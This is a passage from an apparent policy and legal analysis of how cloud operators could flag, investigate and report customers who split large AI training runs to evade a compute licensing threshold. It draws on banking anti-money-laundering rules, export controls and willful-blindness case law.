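A flagged customer is 43 times as likely as the average customer to be running unlicensed training, but about 22 of every 23 flagged customers are innocent. As with the training classifiers, this is because lawful customers far outnumber unlawful ones.

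Now suppose the operator finds a second flag with the same rates, and that the two are independent. This means that within each group, lawful and unlicensed, customers that show one flag are no more likely than others to show the other. The second flag then leaves

unlicensed customers with both flags: 90 × 0.90 = 81

lawful customers with both flags: 1,998 × 0.02 ≈ 40

chance that a customer with both flags is unlicensed: 81 ÷ (81 + 40) ≈ 67%

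Real flags are often correlated. For example, a shared payer and shared storage are both normal for two companies in the same corporate group. If half of the lawful customers that show the first flag also show the second, 999 lawful customers have both, and the probability that a customer with both is training without a license is only 81 ÷ 1,080 = 7.5%. If every customer that shows the first flag also shows the second, the probability stays at 4.3%. A rule that requires two flags before an operator must act should therefore not accept two signs of the same thing. A shared payer and a load that contradicts the customer's stated use are much more informative together than a shared payer and a shared signatory.

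The results also depend heavily on how rare unlicensed training is, which the regulator will not know at first:

| Share of large customers that are unlicensed | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 67% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% | 17% |

Before the law took effect, a regulator could measure the share of lawful customers who show each pattern. Operators already have large customers, presumably nearly all lawful, and could count how many show it. Lowering this share would also help more than catching more unlicensed customers. Cutting it from 2% to 1% would raise the probability that a customer with one flag is unlicensed from 4.3% to 8.3%, whereas catching every unlicensed customer would raise it only to 4.8%.

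At 4.3%, an operator does not have knowledge under any definition based on high probability. Even 67% might fall short, since one commenter on BIS's 2004 proposal thought ordinary people would take "high probability" to mean 80% or more. But an inquiry can be worthwhile at much lower probabilities. If each inquiry costs $5,000, as in the earlier example of a records check, questioning every customer with one flag costs about $116,000 for each unlicensed customer among them. Refusing them all would turn away about 22 lawful customers for each unlicensed one. If each wanted an account like those in the running example, the operator would lose about $1.6 billion in revenue.

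Operators should have to inquire at a far lower probability of a violation than would justify a refusal or a penalty. Export-control procedure already works this way, because an exporter has to look into a red flag without first estimating how likely a violation is. If the duty to inquire depended on high probability, operators would have to ask only when they more or less knew the answer.

### Adding up accounts

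The two front companies can stay below the threshold only if the operator counts their accounts separately. Banks have had the same problem with structuring for decades. American banking law specifies when banks must add transactions together, and it forbids customers to split them to avoid reporting.

*§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day across all its domestic branches. An operator should similarly have to add up a customer's use across all its data centers, as BIS now does for linked data centers.

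The period would have to be much longer than a day. Even a 30-day period would miss the two accounts in the example, which take almost all of their 98 days to reach the threshold. A 12-month period would cover the whole run.

Deciding when two companies count as one is harder. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that administers these rules, addressed the question in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). Banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. Facts the bank learns in the ordinary course of business can rebut this presumption, for instance if the businesses share both staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. In FinCEN's example, two companies with the same owner and address continually mix their funds. If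 they deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report the combined $11,000.

This is a sensible starting point for cloud operators, because it treats shared ownership as relevant but not conclusive. In the running example, the single bank account that pays both invoices resembles one business paying another's expenses, so the operator could reasonably add the two customers' computation together. But unlike cash, which is totaled regardless of what the depositor plans to do with it, computation counts together for licensing purposes only if it goes into one model. The combined total should therefore oblige the operator to ask whether it does, and the customers to answer, but should not by itself establish anyone's guilt.

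The casino version of the rule, § 1021.313 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is stricter. A casino is deemed to know about multiple transactions if any employee acting within the scope of the job knows about them, including from examining the casino's books and logs. The rule for banks has no such sentence. A training law would do better to copy the casino version, since it leaves less room to argue about whose knowledge counts. But it may not cover an operator whose contracts and network teams each knew half of the facts. The simplest remedy would be to require a monthly comparison of the payers, owners and signatories of all accounts above a quarter of the threshold.

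Adding up a developer's usage doesn't help if the developer rents its second cluster from a competitor, a tactic that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls "compute structuring." In banking, the ban on splitting transactions applies to the customer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* forbids anyone to structure a transaction, or to help someone else do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Structuring can involve transactions of any size, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, so a customer can break the law even if no single bank has a transaction large enough to report. A licensing law would need an equivalent offense for developers that divide one run between operators, and the ban on helping would cover an operator that proposed the division.

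The ban depends on purpose, so orders just below the threshold are only a weak flag. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators told banks that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must report them only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the rules. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* reports that a Treasury under secretary called it inefficient and unnecessary to spend time and money reporting structuring data about legitimate businesses.

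The case for leniency is stronger for training than for cash deposits. Splitting a deposit to avoid a report is illegal even if the money is legitimate, but the threshold allows a developer to train a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP because it doesn't want to apply for a license. Many people will stop just short of any legal limit, and a regulator that treats them all as suspects has in effect lowered the limit.

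The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) went straight from a pattern to a penalty when it seized money from people whose cash deposits looked like structuring. It mostly used civil forfeiture, which does not require a criminal conviction. Its inspector general, TIGTA, later examined a sample of these cases. The money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations where auditors could determine its source, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) also concluded that the IRS had compromised the rights of some people and businesses. Owners had to prove their innocence, and many gave up.

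The 91% figure suggests that the pattern was a poor guide to the serious crime the seizures were meant to disrupt. Some of the owners may still have broken the law, because structuring is illegal even when the money was earned legally. The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014 and stopped pursuing seizures where the money came from legal sources. A cloud operator that cut off every customer with two linked accounts would make a similar mistake, and a startup that lost its cluster halfway through training might also give up before it could clear its name.

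### Fixed lists, open standards and vagueness

With a fixed list, operators know what to look for, and an auditor can check whether they looked. But evaders can read the list too. In the invented example, suppose that after publication only 30% of unlicensed customers still show the flag, because the others have opened separate bank accounts. The probability that a customer showing the flag is unlicensed then falls from 4.3% to 1.5%. Keeping the list secret would slow this down, but operators would have to know what was on it, and large developers could learn it from them, since these developers rent from operators, hire their engineers and in some cases own the operators. Publication also has some benefit, because evaders have to spend time and money avoiding each flag.

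Under an open standard, the regulator describes the result it wants and lets the operator choose the method. BIS did this in January 2026, when it required "rigorous" customer checks at data centers receiving certain chips. This lets a good compliance team respond to evasion tactics that no regulator has anticipated, and it stops a lazy team from using a completed checklist as an excuse. But an operator may not learn what "rigorous" requires until the regulator finds its checks inadequate.

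The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the 11 red flags it published in May 2025 as a "non-exhaustive" list, so an exporter that has checked all 11 still can't be sure it has finished. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) complains that the accompanying policy "threatens to punish" companies that lack the required knowledge and so commit no formal violation. That complaint is partly about BIS's power to restrict a company without proving an offense, but an open-ended list makes that problem worse.

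American courts can strike down a law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, but they tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can be expected to read the relevant rules and may be able to ask the regulator what they mean. It also accepted that vagueness matters less where penalties are civil or where the law requires a guilty state of mind. A vague list of red flags might survive in court, particularly if it only triggered questions. It would still be a bad list, because operators would protect themselves by turning away unusual customers.

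A drafter could reduce the problem by treating listed and unlisted circumstances differently. Every operator would have to inquire when it saw a listed flag, whatever its staff thought. An unlisted circumstance would create the same duty only if someone at the operator found it suspicious. Nobody would face a penalty for failing to guess what belonged on the list, but a manager who noticed something odd could not ignore it just because it was not listed. Some operators would escape liability because their staff were slow to see what others would have seen. That seems acceptable, since the regulator can add the missing flag later.

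Listed flags have to be exact for this to work. The one for linked accounts might read:

> Accounts in different names are a red flag if they share a payer, a signatory or a storage volume and if their combined capacity, at 40% utilization, would exceed the licensing threshold within any 12-month period.

An operator can turn a rule about shared payers, signatories and storage into a database query. A developer could evade the rule by using different ones for each account, but the operator knows when it has complied, which answers the objection that the standard is too vague.

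A list can also exempt innocent patterns. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems from its November rule on remote access, and a training law could exempt public weather services, for example. Evaders may imitate any exempt pattern, so each exemption should depend on a fact the operator can verify, such as a contract with a government forecasting office, rather than on the customer's description of its own work.

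### Nationality and size

Several of BIS's red flags concern where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters. That is reasonable for export controls because the license requirement itself depends on location. A training license would apply to everyone, so knowing whether a customer's parent company was in Shenzhen or Ohio would not help an operator tell whether the customer had one.

Private companies may go further than the law requires. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Nvidia told cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A chip supplier can easily apply this threshold, but it is a crude way to find misuse. An operator could meet it while hosting one dangerous Chinese customer, or fail it because it served hundreds of Chinese online shops.

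Nationality would be a poor red flag even if unlicensed training turned out to be more common among customers from certain countries, which is possible. Most customers from any country would still be lawful, and they could not clear themselves by giving an explanation, as they could for a strange invoice. Nationality would also stop being useful evidence once evaders registered their front companies elsewhere, which costs a few hundred dollars in many places, but honest companies would still be refused.

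Flags that don't refer to nationality can have the same effect. BIS's list includes suspicious differences between the English and non-English versions of a company's website. A company with only an English website can't trigger that flag. The flag may still be worth having, but a regulator should check which customers trigger each flag and narrow any that foreigners mostly set off, for innocent reasons.

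Small companies need protection for a different reason. A legitimate startup with eight employees and no website can look like a front. Limiting the flags to customers with thousands of chips spares most small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using the size of a training run to decide which models to regulate, argues that size limits set at the right level can avoid burdening startups and academic researchers. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper and smaller organizations can reach the same threshold.

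BIS limited its flag for home addresses to orders too large for personal use. Similarly, a training law should not count a company's recent founding against it, but it could require the cloud operator to ask a three-week-old company where it is getting the $71 million for a 98-day rental. A letter from the investor's bank should usually be enough to answer that question.

### Keeping the list current

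Red flags lose their value as technology changes. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, observes that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold remain harmless. Better methods for training across distant sites threaten the first condition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites startups that have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and research suggesting that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines.

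That would make the flag for traffic between clusters much less useful. Two unrelated customers rarely send each other a terabyte a day, but a hundredth of that is ten gigabytes, which a company might send to a business partner for ordinary reasons. The regulator could lower the limit and accept more false alarms, or rely more on shared payers and owners, which do not depend on how the developer trains its model. *The Closing Window* also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between sites, but concedes that a competent developer might hide them.

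The list should therefore be in a regulation, which an agency can amend, and the five tests that every flag must pass should be in the statute. Each year, operators would report how many inquiries each flag had caused and how many of those had uncovered unlicensed training. The regulator could then drop the flags that only waste time. FinCEN has begun something similar. Its 2025 answers drew on feedback from banks, and the Treasury official quoted in FinCEN (2025) wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity."

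FinCEN's experience also shows how advice can become an obligation in practice. In October 2000, it suggested that banks file a new report at least every 90 days if suspicious activity continued. People came to read this as requiring a separate review of the customer after each report, and FinCEN did not correct them until 2025. A licensing authority could avoid a similar misunderstanding by having every flag expire, perhaps after two years, unless the authority publishes its reasons for renewing it.

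If a flag for shared bank accounts has no hits in the yearly figures for two years, it may be useless, or evaders may have stopped sharing accounts because of it. The regulator could look at what evaders who were caught had done to avoid the flag, and keep it if avoiding it took real effort. When the regulator adds a flag, operators should have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to check their existing customers for it. A 98-day run already under way would then not escape, and no operator would be at fault for having missed the pattern before it was listed.

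## Investigating a red flag and deciding what to do

At the invented rates used earlier, about 22 of every 23 customers with one red flag were training lawfully, so an operator needs a way to clear them quickly and still catch the one who was not. Under BIS's six steps, an exporter inquires and then proceeds or stops, but there is no deadline for inquiring. American banks and securities firms have more experience with deadlines, because anti-money-laundering law has long required them to examine unusual transactions and report those they cannot explain.

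### The duty to report in finance

The report, called a suspicious activity report (SAR), goes to FinCEN in confidence. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which settled a case against the broker Canaccord Genuity, sets out the test for securities firms. A firm must report transactions totaling at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they involve illegal money, evade the reporting rules or use the firm to facilitate a crime. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or that is out of character for the customer, if it knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

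That last category suits cloud operators best, because a good answer from the customer removes the duty to report. The standard is also lower than knowledge under the export rules, because a firm can suspect something without thinking it highly probable.

The deadlines for suspicious activity reports do not suit cloud operators. A firm has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If the activity continues, the timeline published by the credit-union regulator, NCUA (2025), puts the next report at 150 days after detection. An operator that noticed the shared bank account on day 10 of the 98-day run could wait until day 160 to file its follow-up, two months after the developer had finished.

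Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it has reported. Appeals courts disagree about whether this covers a report made without a good-faith suspicion. A training law should require good faith, because some operators build AI models themselves and could use a report to stop a competitor's training run. The protection covers only the report, so a bank that reports a money launderer and knowingly keeps moving the money can still face prosecution.

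The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report, because a warned suspect can destroy evidence or move the money, but it may discuss the underlying facts. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, confirms that a bank can ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. It can also say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud. The regulators accept that the customer may then guess that a report was filed.

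### From the alert to the answers

The procedure proposed below gives the operator ten days from the alert to reach a decision, and the customer's chips normally keep running during that time. Stopping both clusters in the running example would cost $1.44 million a day in rent, while each extra day of training adds only about 1% of the licensing threshold, so a ten-day wait is tolerable early in a run. If the accounts would cross the threshold in less than ten days, the operator should decide before they do.

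**Recording the flag.** The operator's software should open a record as soon as a listed flag appears, with the account numbers and the data that triggered it. Nobody should be able to close the record without giving a reason specific to that customer. FinCEN's *UBS Consent Order* (2026) describes what happened without such safeguards at UBS Financial Services, a securities firm. The firm had a manual report for checking foreign-currency transfers from one type of account. When transfers from other types turned up in it, staff closed the alerts as "generated in error" without checking whether any other system was monitoring those transfers properly. Later, a payments team changed a label from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and the new monitoring system stopped receiving the affected transfers. An operator could catch this kind of failure by creating a fake pair of linked accounts every month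 and checking whether an alert appears.

Within a day, the record should go to a compliance officer whose pay does not depend on the contract. The account manager can supply facts but cannot close the alert, and an executive who overrules the officer should have to sign a statement of the reasons. The officer also needs time and training. Until late 2021, Canaccord had four employees, all with other duties, to review more than 100 different reports. One filtered a daily report of up to 50,000 lines to "manage" the workload, without regard to which trades were risky. Two falsified records of reviews they had not done. Their superiors never asked why reports covering several years had not led to a single escalation.

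**Looking for related accounts.** The officer has two days to search the operator's records for shared payers, owners, signatories and storage, and for traffic between clusters. The officer should also look for earlier alerts about the same customer, which Canaccord did not require its investigators to do. Shared ownership is the hardest to establish. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. An operator therefore can't count on a federal record of who owns two companies in Ohio, and has to ask for shareholder registers and bank letters. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) illustrates why a domestic address is no substitute for these documents.

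A related account may also be with a competing cloud operator. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that FinCEN has clarified what banks may tell one another to stop scams, and that a banking group wants Congress to put the protection for such sharing into law. Cloud operators would need similar permission to ask each other about a payer.

**Questioning the customer.** The questions should be narrow enough that a false answer is risky. If one account pays two customers' bills, the officer might ask each customer who owns the account, why it pays the bill, whether the customer exchanges training data or model updates with any other customer, and how large its training run will be. The officer should send the questions to each customer separately, on the same day. The officer should not tell either customer the other's name, because if they are unrelated,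 even the fact that one is a customer may be confidential. The customers have three days to answer and five to produce documents.

A document from a third party that the operator has contacted itself, or a measurement from the operator's own equipment, would be enough evidence to resolve a red flag. A customer's signed statement that it obeys the law would not. One of Canaccord's customers, an investment partnership in the Cayman Islands, sent one-page certificates each year stating that it had an anti-money-laundering program. Over about two years, the assets it said it managed rose from $28 million to more than $500 million, and Canaccord did not investigate the increase.

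If the customer says it has a license, the officer should confirm the number, holder, permitted size and dates with the authority that issued it, using contact details from the authority's own website. This should take minutes if the authority has an online register, and three days at most if it doesn't. The operator should not suspend a customer merely because the authority is slow. If the customer says it needs no license, the operator has to check the facts behind that claim. In the running example, that means finding out whether there are two models or one.

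### Choosing what to do

The answers should lead to one or more of five decisions.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Effect | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A third-party document or the operator's own measurements support the explanation | The officer closes the alert with reasons and sets a date for another check | None |
| Limit | The flag is unexplained, and there is a second independent flag or an answer is late | The chips keep running, but the customer gets no more of them and can send out little data | Ten days |
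| Suspend | Unlicensed training is more likely than not, after the customer has had a chance to answer | The operator saves a copy of the model and halts the chips | 14 days, unless the authority issues a notice |
| Report | Reasonable grounds for suspicion remain after the inquiry | The authority receives the record, including the customer's side | Within a day of the decision |
| Refuse | The customer will not answer, or the authority confirms that it needs a license and has none | The operator ends the contract or declines the order | The customer may reapply with new evidence |

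Limiting an account controls the main danger, that the customer will move the model elsewhere, with little disruption. If the operator caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to transfer out. A developer in the middle of a run seldom needs to move the whole model, so an innocent one would barely notice. The contract or the statute must authorize the cap, since the customer has paid for the connection.

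Limits can also become a way of avoiding a decision. Canaccord decided in June 2020 to close the account of a customer that traded almost worthless stocks, then changed its mind and asked the customer to diversify. The customer kept trading only such stocks, and between June and October it made trades that regulators later charged as manipulation. Canaccord's partner firm, which settled the trades, eventually refused to handle them. A limit should therefore lapse on a fixed date, when the officer must choose one of the other options.

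An operator can report a customer and still continue the service, but it then needs to know whether it could be held liable. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 addresses this problem for banks, which can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to a suspicious transaction. If the agency does not refuse within seven working days, the bank may go ahead and has a defense to the main money-laundering offenses. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait a further 31 days, which a court can extend. A licensing authority could use the same procedure, provided that its failure to reply protects only operators that disclosed everything they knew. It would receive far fewer reports than the National Crime Agency does and should be able to answer them in time.

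### One alert, two endings

On day 10 of the running example, the operator's software finds that one bank account has paid the bills of both companies, here called Alder and Birch, and that the companies' combined capacity exceeds 10^26 FLOP. At the rates assumed earlier, the chance that they are training without a required license is now 4.3%.

In the innocent version, the payer is an investment fund that owns 30% of each company and pays its startups' largest bills directly. Alder is training a model of protein structures and Birch a speech model. The fund's bank confirms the arrangement. But two companies with a common investor could still be training one model, so the operator's own measurements count for more. The clusters exchange less than a gigabyte a day, and neither sends much data anywhere else, which makes it unlikely that they are exchanging updates through a third site. Suppose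 that heavy traffic appears in 90% of unlicensed split runs and 2% of lawful cases. Of the 90 unlicensed and 1,998 lawful customers with the first flag, its absence leaves

unlicensed: 90 × 0.10 = 9

lawful: 1,998 × 0.98 ≈ 1,958

chance that the customer is unlicensed: 9 ÷ (9 + 1,958) ≈ 0.46%

The officer closes the alert on day 17, and neither company has lost an hour of computing.

In the evasive version, the search on day 11 finds that the clusters exchange 40 terabytes a day, enough to send a two-terabyte model ten times in each direction. With two independent flags, the chance rises to about 67%. The officer caps outgoing data at once but lets the chips keep running for now, because one company might be selling data to the other, and another week of computing while the officer asks questions adds only about 7% of the threshold. Alder replies that the payer is "a financing partner" and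 that its owners are confidential. Birch sends a certificate of legal compliance. Neither explains the traffic, even after a second request. On day 19, when the accounts have performed about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the officer suspends both and reports them.

The operator should hold a record like this in each case:

| Entry | Innocent version | Evasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Day 10: shared payer, combined capacity above the threshold | Day 10: the same |
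| Decision-maker | Compliance officer, from day 11 | Compliance officer, from day 11; account manager asked on day 12 to close the alert, and the officer declined |
| Related accounts | Common investor with 30% of each; separate founders and storage; under 1 gigabyte a day between clusters | Owners unknown; 40 terabytes a day between clusters |
| Questions and answers | Sent day 12; full answers day 15; investment contracts and bank letter day 17 | Sent day 12; partial answers day 15; second request day 16; no reply by day 19 |
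| License check | None held; each run is about half the threshold, and the evidence supports two separate runs | Authority confirms on day 16 that neither company holds a license |
| Best innocent explanation | A fund paying the bills of two unrelated startups | One company supplying data to the other; neither company claimed this |
| Decision | Continue | Limit on day 11; suspend and report on day 19 |
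| Next check | Traffic weekly until both runs end | Suspension lapses on day 33 without an official notice |

To fill in the entry for the best innocent explanation, the officer has to consider whether the customer simply answered badly. American banks do not have to document a decision not to report, as NCUA confirmed in 2025. That is sensible for institutions that review millions of alerts, but an operator has few customers this large, and writing a page of reasons takes very little effort relative to the size of a $141 million contract. That page is also the operator's best protection if it later learns that Alder and Birch deceived it.

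The suspension letter to Alder can mention the unexplained payer and the traffic with an unnamed customer. It should explain how to challenge the suspension but not reveal that the operator has made a report. Keeping the report secret permanently would be hard to justify, so the ban on disclosing it might expire after 30 days unless the authority gives a reason to extend it.

### When fines produce too many reports

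*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that sees signs of money laundering and a government that relies on the bank's reports to choose whom to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it fails to report a launderer. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions that are less suspicious. Past a certain point, the reports no longer help the government tell the suspicious transactions from the others. In a 2006 draft, Takáts found the available evidence consistent with this and proposed lower fines and a fee for each report.

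The effect could be extreme for cloud operators. Let q be the chance that a customer is unlicensed, d the chance that the authorities discover and prove a failure to report, F the fine, and r the cost of reporting. An operator that cares only about money reports whenever

qdF > r

If a report costs $10,000, d is one half and the fine is $282 million, it pays to report any customer for whom q exceeds 0.007%. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 large customers (0.1%) was unlicensed, so the operator would report every large customer, whether or not it had raised a flag. The next table shows the result if the authority can investigate 200 reports and has to pick them at random.

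| Customers that operators report | Reports | Unlicensed customers among them | Unlicensed customers the authority finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with two independent flags | 121 | 81 | 81 |
| Those with one flag or more | 2,088 | 90 | about 9 |
| All large customers | 100,000 | 100 | 0 or 1 |

A real authority would rank the reports rather than pick at random if they contained enough information to do so. Each report should therefore include the red flags, the customer's answers and the operator's own estimate.

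Lowering the fine creates another problem, because it took a $282 million fine to stop an operator from keeping a customer it suspected. To get reports only at a 5% chance or higher, the fine would have to fall to $400,000, which is too small to deter an operator with $141 million at stake. The two offenses therefore need separate penalties. The heavy one should apply to an operator that skips the inquiry or keeps serving a customer it knows to be unlicensed, and the light one to an operator that investigated properly but misjudged in good faith whether to report.

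Evidence from banks is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks before and after on-site inspections. Banks reported more after inspections, especially if the authority then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. In the Netherlands, the number of reports fell while their quality improved, possibly because Dutch regulators rely more on cooperation than on punishment. Closer supervision therefore does not necessarily produce useless reports. However, the Italian result concerns inspections and does not show that very large fines are harmless.

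Nobody outside government can easily tell how many reports are useful. In 2017, banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure understates how often the reports are used, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. A licensing authority should tell each cloud operator what became of its reports. Otherwise, the operator's compliance officers will have no way to learn which suspicions were worth reporting.

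US regulators are now trying to reduce low-value work. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programs by their effectiveness instead of technical compliance. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established a program, its regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The Federal Reserve proposed in July to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, Morrison Foerster report. The overhaul was still a proposal in late October, and Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. According to *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule*, by the consultancy K2 Integrity, the subjects FinCEN's proposal leaves out include changes to suspicious activity reports and more openness about how officials use them.

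A training law could adopt the emphasis on results but not the tolerance for isolated failures. A bank that misses one launderer among millions of customers does little damage, but if a cloud operator with 20 large customers misses one unlicensed run, that run may be the only one in the country.

### Customers that operators would rather not serve

Dropping a customer is often safer for a bank than reporting it. In a survey published in 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. The same share had limited, or not offered, accounts for types of customers that drew closer attention from regulators. Many of the closures may have been justified, but a bank that refuses to serve a whole type of business does so regardless of what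 any one customer did. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, most often delayed transfers.

Cloud operators earn too much from each large customer to turn any away just to save on compliance, but they might do so for fear of a fine. The customers most at risk are those whose documents take longest to understand. A small laboratory may have no lawyer to answer questions in three days. A university's research office may pay for dozens of unrelated projects, which would constantly trigger the shared-payer flag if its rentals were large enough. A foreign company's ownership records may be in a language the compliance officer cannot read.

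Most of these customers rent too little to trigger any flag. For the rest, the procedure can be adjusted without losing its purpose. A university could explain its shared payer once a year, though the explanation would not cover heavy traffic between two of its clusters. A foreign or very small customer could have five extra days to provide documents while the cap on outgoing data stays in place. The law could also protect operators that follow the procedure from liability for honest mistakes, which would remove much of their incentive to refuse unusual customers.

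Wrongly suspended customers need more protection than this. At a 67% chance of unlicensed training, one suspension in three would affect a lawful customer, and 14 days without chips could ruin a startup. The operator should give the customer written reasons on the day it suspends service. A second compliance officer who had no part in the decision should review it within three days, and the customer should be able to appeal to a judge, who rules within seven. The appeal concerns the suspension and the facts behind it, so the judge can hear it without revealing whether the operator made a report. If the authority issues no notice by day 14, the operator must either lift the suspension or end the contract, and must return the customer's model in both cases.

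Officials may cause some exclusion by hinting that a customer is unwelcome. In 2026, US bank regulators adopted rules that forbid the regulators themselves from pushing banks to drop customers for their political or religious views, or solely because a customer's lawful but disfavored business might harm the bank's reputation. A licensing authority needs the same restraint. If it wants an operator to stop serving a customer, it should have to issue an official notice that the customer can challenge. Operators should remain free to choose their customers, but one that rejects a large order because of a red flag should have to record the flag and the customer's response. The authority could then compare refusal rates for universities, new companies and foreign customers, and question any operator that turned away an entire group.

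## Proving that an operator was willfully blind

Suppose that nobody suspended Alder and Birch, the two front companies in the running example. They finished their 98-day run, and a year later a former employee told the licensing authority that the two had trained a single model. A prosecutor must now use the operator's invoices, traffic records and emails to show what the operator's staff believed at the time. People seldom write down that they are avoiding the truth, so most of the proof will be indirect. American courts worked out how to weigh such proof mainly in drug cases, and the Supreme Court stated the current test in a patent case about deep fryers.

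### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

The defendant in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976) had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car north, and that he had not known about the drugs. But there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had deliberately avoided finding out what it held.

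The crime required Jewell to act "knowingly." The trial judge told the jury that it could still convict if his ignorance resulted solely and entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The appeals court upheld the conviction nine to four. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to "know" things without being certain of them. He added that drug couriers would exploit a rule that excused them for not looking.

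Browning relied on section 2.02(7) of the American Law Institute's 1962 Model Penal Code. Under this section, people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The EAR use the same high-probability phrase but leave out the exception. A manager who sees strong evidence that two accounts are linked but sincerely believes the customers' denials lacks knowledge under the code, however gullible that belief is. But BIS could argue that awareness of the evidence was enough under the EAR.

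Anthony Kennedy, then an appeals judge, wrote for the four dissenters that the instruction to Jewell's jury had omitted both the high probability and the exception. He gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico who decides to take home a wrapped package his mother gave him without finding out what is inside. The child is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. An operator with a policy of never opening customers' files has likewise chosen not to learn what they contain, but that choice is innocent if the operator has no particular reason to suspect anyone.

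The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, its current model jury instruction, meets most of Kennedy's objections. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that a fact was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. They cannot convict a defendant who actually believed the fact was false, or who was simply careless or foolish.

### The deep-fryer case

SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer with a cool exterior. The American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer that had no US patent markings because it was made for a foreign market, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter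 saying the design did not infringe any of the patents he had found.

SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent. The lower court held Pentalpha liable because it had been deliberately indifferent to a known risk that SEB had a patent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (2011), eight of the nine justices rejected that test as too broad but upheld the verdict, because the evidence also satisfied a stricter one. Justice Samuel Alito set out two requirements for willful blindness:

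1. The defendant actually believed it highly probable that the fact was true.
2. The defendant deliberately did something to avoid finding out.

Alito explained that a reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing, while a negligent one should have known of such a risk but did not. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that two customers, Alder and Birch, are training a single model, and takes their money anyway. The manager may be reckless but is not willfully blind, even after telling staff not to compare the accounts, because 20% is not a high probability.

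Nobody at Pentalpha had admitted to suspecting a patent, so Alito inferred the suspicion from the circumstances. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's technology valuable enough to copy. Its president, John Sham, was named as an inventor on numerous US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually carry no US patent markings. Even stronger evidence was that Sham didn't tell the lawyer checking Pentalpha's fryer for patent problems that it was a copy of SEB's. Similarly, if an operator hired an outside auditor to review its largest accounts without mentioning that one bank account pays for two of them, the auditor's clean report would be evidence against the operator.

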